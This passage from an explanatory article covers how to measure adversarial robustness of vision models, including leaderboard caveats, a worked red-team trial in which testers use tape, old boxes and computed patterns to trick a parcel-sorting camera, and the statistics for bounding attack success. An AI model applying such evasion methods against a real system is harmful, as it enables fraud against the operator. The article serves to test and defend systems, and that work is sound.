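MeanSparse is an extra step that filters out small variations inside a trained network. Under AutoAttack it seemed to improve the leading model by 1.6 percentage points, but a tailored attack left the modified model 0.6 points below the original. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust, at 75.28%, because it ranks models by their AutoAttack scores.

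Small departures from the standard test matter at this level. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which still ranks the 2024 model first, used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four attacks. Its scores are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

The top score has risen from 44% in 2018 to nearly 74%, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of these tiny pictures under changes that people hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top RobustBench score is 42.66%.

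### What a small-perturbation score leaves out

A RobustBench score covers one kind of change, and a model that resists that kind can fail under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading models using several measures of the size of a change and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. None of these measures covers an old orange label, which is too large and visible to count as a small change.

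The score also doesn't show how much accuracy models lose on ordinary inputs when they are made robust. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on clean images, depending on the test. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points. Bunzel used published accuracies instead of retraining each pair of models under the same conditions, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

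If the depot handles 20,000 parcels a night and loses 8.5 points of accuracy, it will missort 1,700 more each night. Those errors could easily cost more than the fraud. The drop in accuracy might be smaller for a task as simple as finding an orange label, but the company has to measure it before choosing a robust model.

A leaderboard score is useful for comparing training methods or choosing a model to start from, but it doesn't reflect the barcode scan, the light in the depot or what a sender can do for 10p.

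### Attacking the parcel camera

The company hires two teams of attackers. One gets only what a dishonest sender would have: a supply of parcels, a similar public model and the delivery dates. The other gets the model the camera runs and a description of its defences. Both teams may use tape and old boxes as well as computed patterns, and the company pays them for each design that works.

The search for a good design has to be separate from the final measurement. Suppose the teams try 50 designs on ten parcels each, and every design has a true success rate of 5%. There is a 99% chance that at least one design will succeed on two or more parcels by luck, and so score 20% or higher. The testers should pick the most promising design, freeze it, and measure it again on new parcels.

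In the final trial, the testers send 300 parcels with the frozen design through the depot, ten on each of 30 evenings. Six leave on express vans, a rate of 2%.

### How much a result proves

Six successes in 300 attempts is a rate of 2%, which is below the pass mark of 2.5%. But the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3.9%, so the company cannot yet say that cheating is unprofitable.

When no attack succeeds, the rule used earlier for the silicone masks gives the upper limit. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n independent failures in a row at a true rate of p, equal to 5%:

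upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tests with no success | True rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect result in 100 tests would therefore not be enough for the depot either. It needs about 120.

The company changes the belt so that a parcel cannot reach an express van until a machine has read its barcode and confirmed payment. Repeating the old attack would show only that the change stops that attack, so both teams design new attacks with full knowledge of the new system. This time, none of the 300 parcels with their best new design reaches an express van.

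The formula gives an upper limit of 1%, but parcels sent on the same evening share the same light and staff, so they are not fully independent. If testers send m parcels each evening and the correlation between results from the same evening is r, the number of independent tests is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten parcels an evening and a correlation of 0.1 within each evening, the 300 parcels give about as much information as 158 independent tests. The upper limit rises to 1.9%, which is still below 2.5%. If the testers had sent all 300 on one evening, the same correlation would have made them equivalent to fewer than ten independent tests.

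A good result from a small sample can still be very uncertain. *Auto-ART* includes a tool for detecting spoiled gradients. The tool caught 11 of 12 known cases (92%), but *Auto-ART* gives a 95% interval of 64% to 100%.

None of these limits covers attacks that the teams did not think of. The 1.9% applies only to one design under the conditions of those 30 evenings. The company should report this rate with the number of designs tried, the time the teams had and the share of genuine express parcels that the new barcode check delays. If it tests several kinds of attack, it should report a separate rate for each, as in the tests of liveness checks.

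### Monitoring after release

Senders will invent new tricks, and the company may change its labels, lights or software. A weekly random check of parcels on the express vans would show whether the trial's success lasts. Because the sample is random and staff know its size, they can estimate what share of all express parcels is unpaid. They cannot calculate an attack success rate, because the check misses failed attempts and staff may not recognise those as attempts anyway.

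Two independent sources of reports can help to estimate how many cases go unnoticed. If the accounts office finds 40 unpaid parcels in a month, drivers report 30, and six parcels are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The 64 different parcels on the two lists would then be about a third of the real number. If both groups tend to notice the same obvious cases, the real number is even higher.

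A low count in a public incident database is weak evidence that a product is safe, because many successful attacks may go unreported and the number of attempts is unknown. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts to fool some type of product and 3% succeed. If victims notice a fifth of the 300 successes, trace a quarter of those to a deceptive input and report a tenth of the ones they trace, the database will receive one or two reports. It would receive just as many from 1,000 attempts with a 30% success rate. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident they could trace to an adversarial example, which could mean that criminals don't use them or that nobody recognises them. A database can still prove that a kind of attack happens, and its descriptions can suggest attacks to include in a test.

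Bug reports from outside researchers are better evidence of how a product fails than of how robust it is. A good report lets the company reproduce a flaw, fix it and add it to later tests. The number of reports depends heavily on how many people are looking and what the company pays them, so a rise after the company starts offering rewards doesn't necessarily mean the product has become weaker.

Surveys can estimate what share of people have experienced an attack, which incident reports cannot, because surveys also reach people who saw none. The British survey of children, for example, could estimate what share had got around an age check. Surveys of security practitioners are harder to interpret because companies with a problem may be more willing to answer, or less willing to admit it. Questions about the most serious risks also measure worry as much as experience, as the OWASP ranking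 of prompt injection suggests.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. These categories are a good source of questions for a threat model. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits, but it is voluntary guidance and does not prescribe a test or a pass mark.

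Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including inputs designed to make a model err. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article does not specify how many attacks to try or what attack success rate is acceptable.

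These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards. If a provider follows those standards, its system will be presumed to comply.

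The parcel camera would probably not count as high-risk, because sorting parcels by delivery speed is not among the listed uses. Until the standards appear, a company that sells a high-risk system has to decide for itself which attackers to test against and how much evidence is enough.
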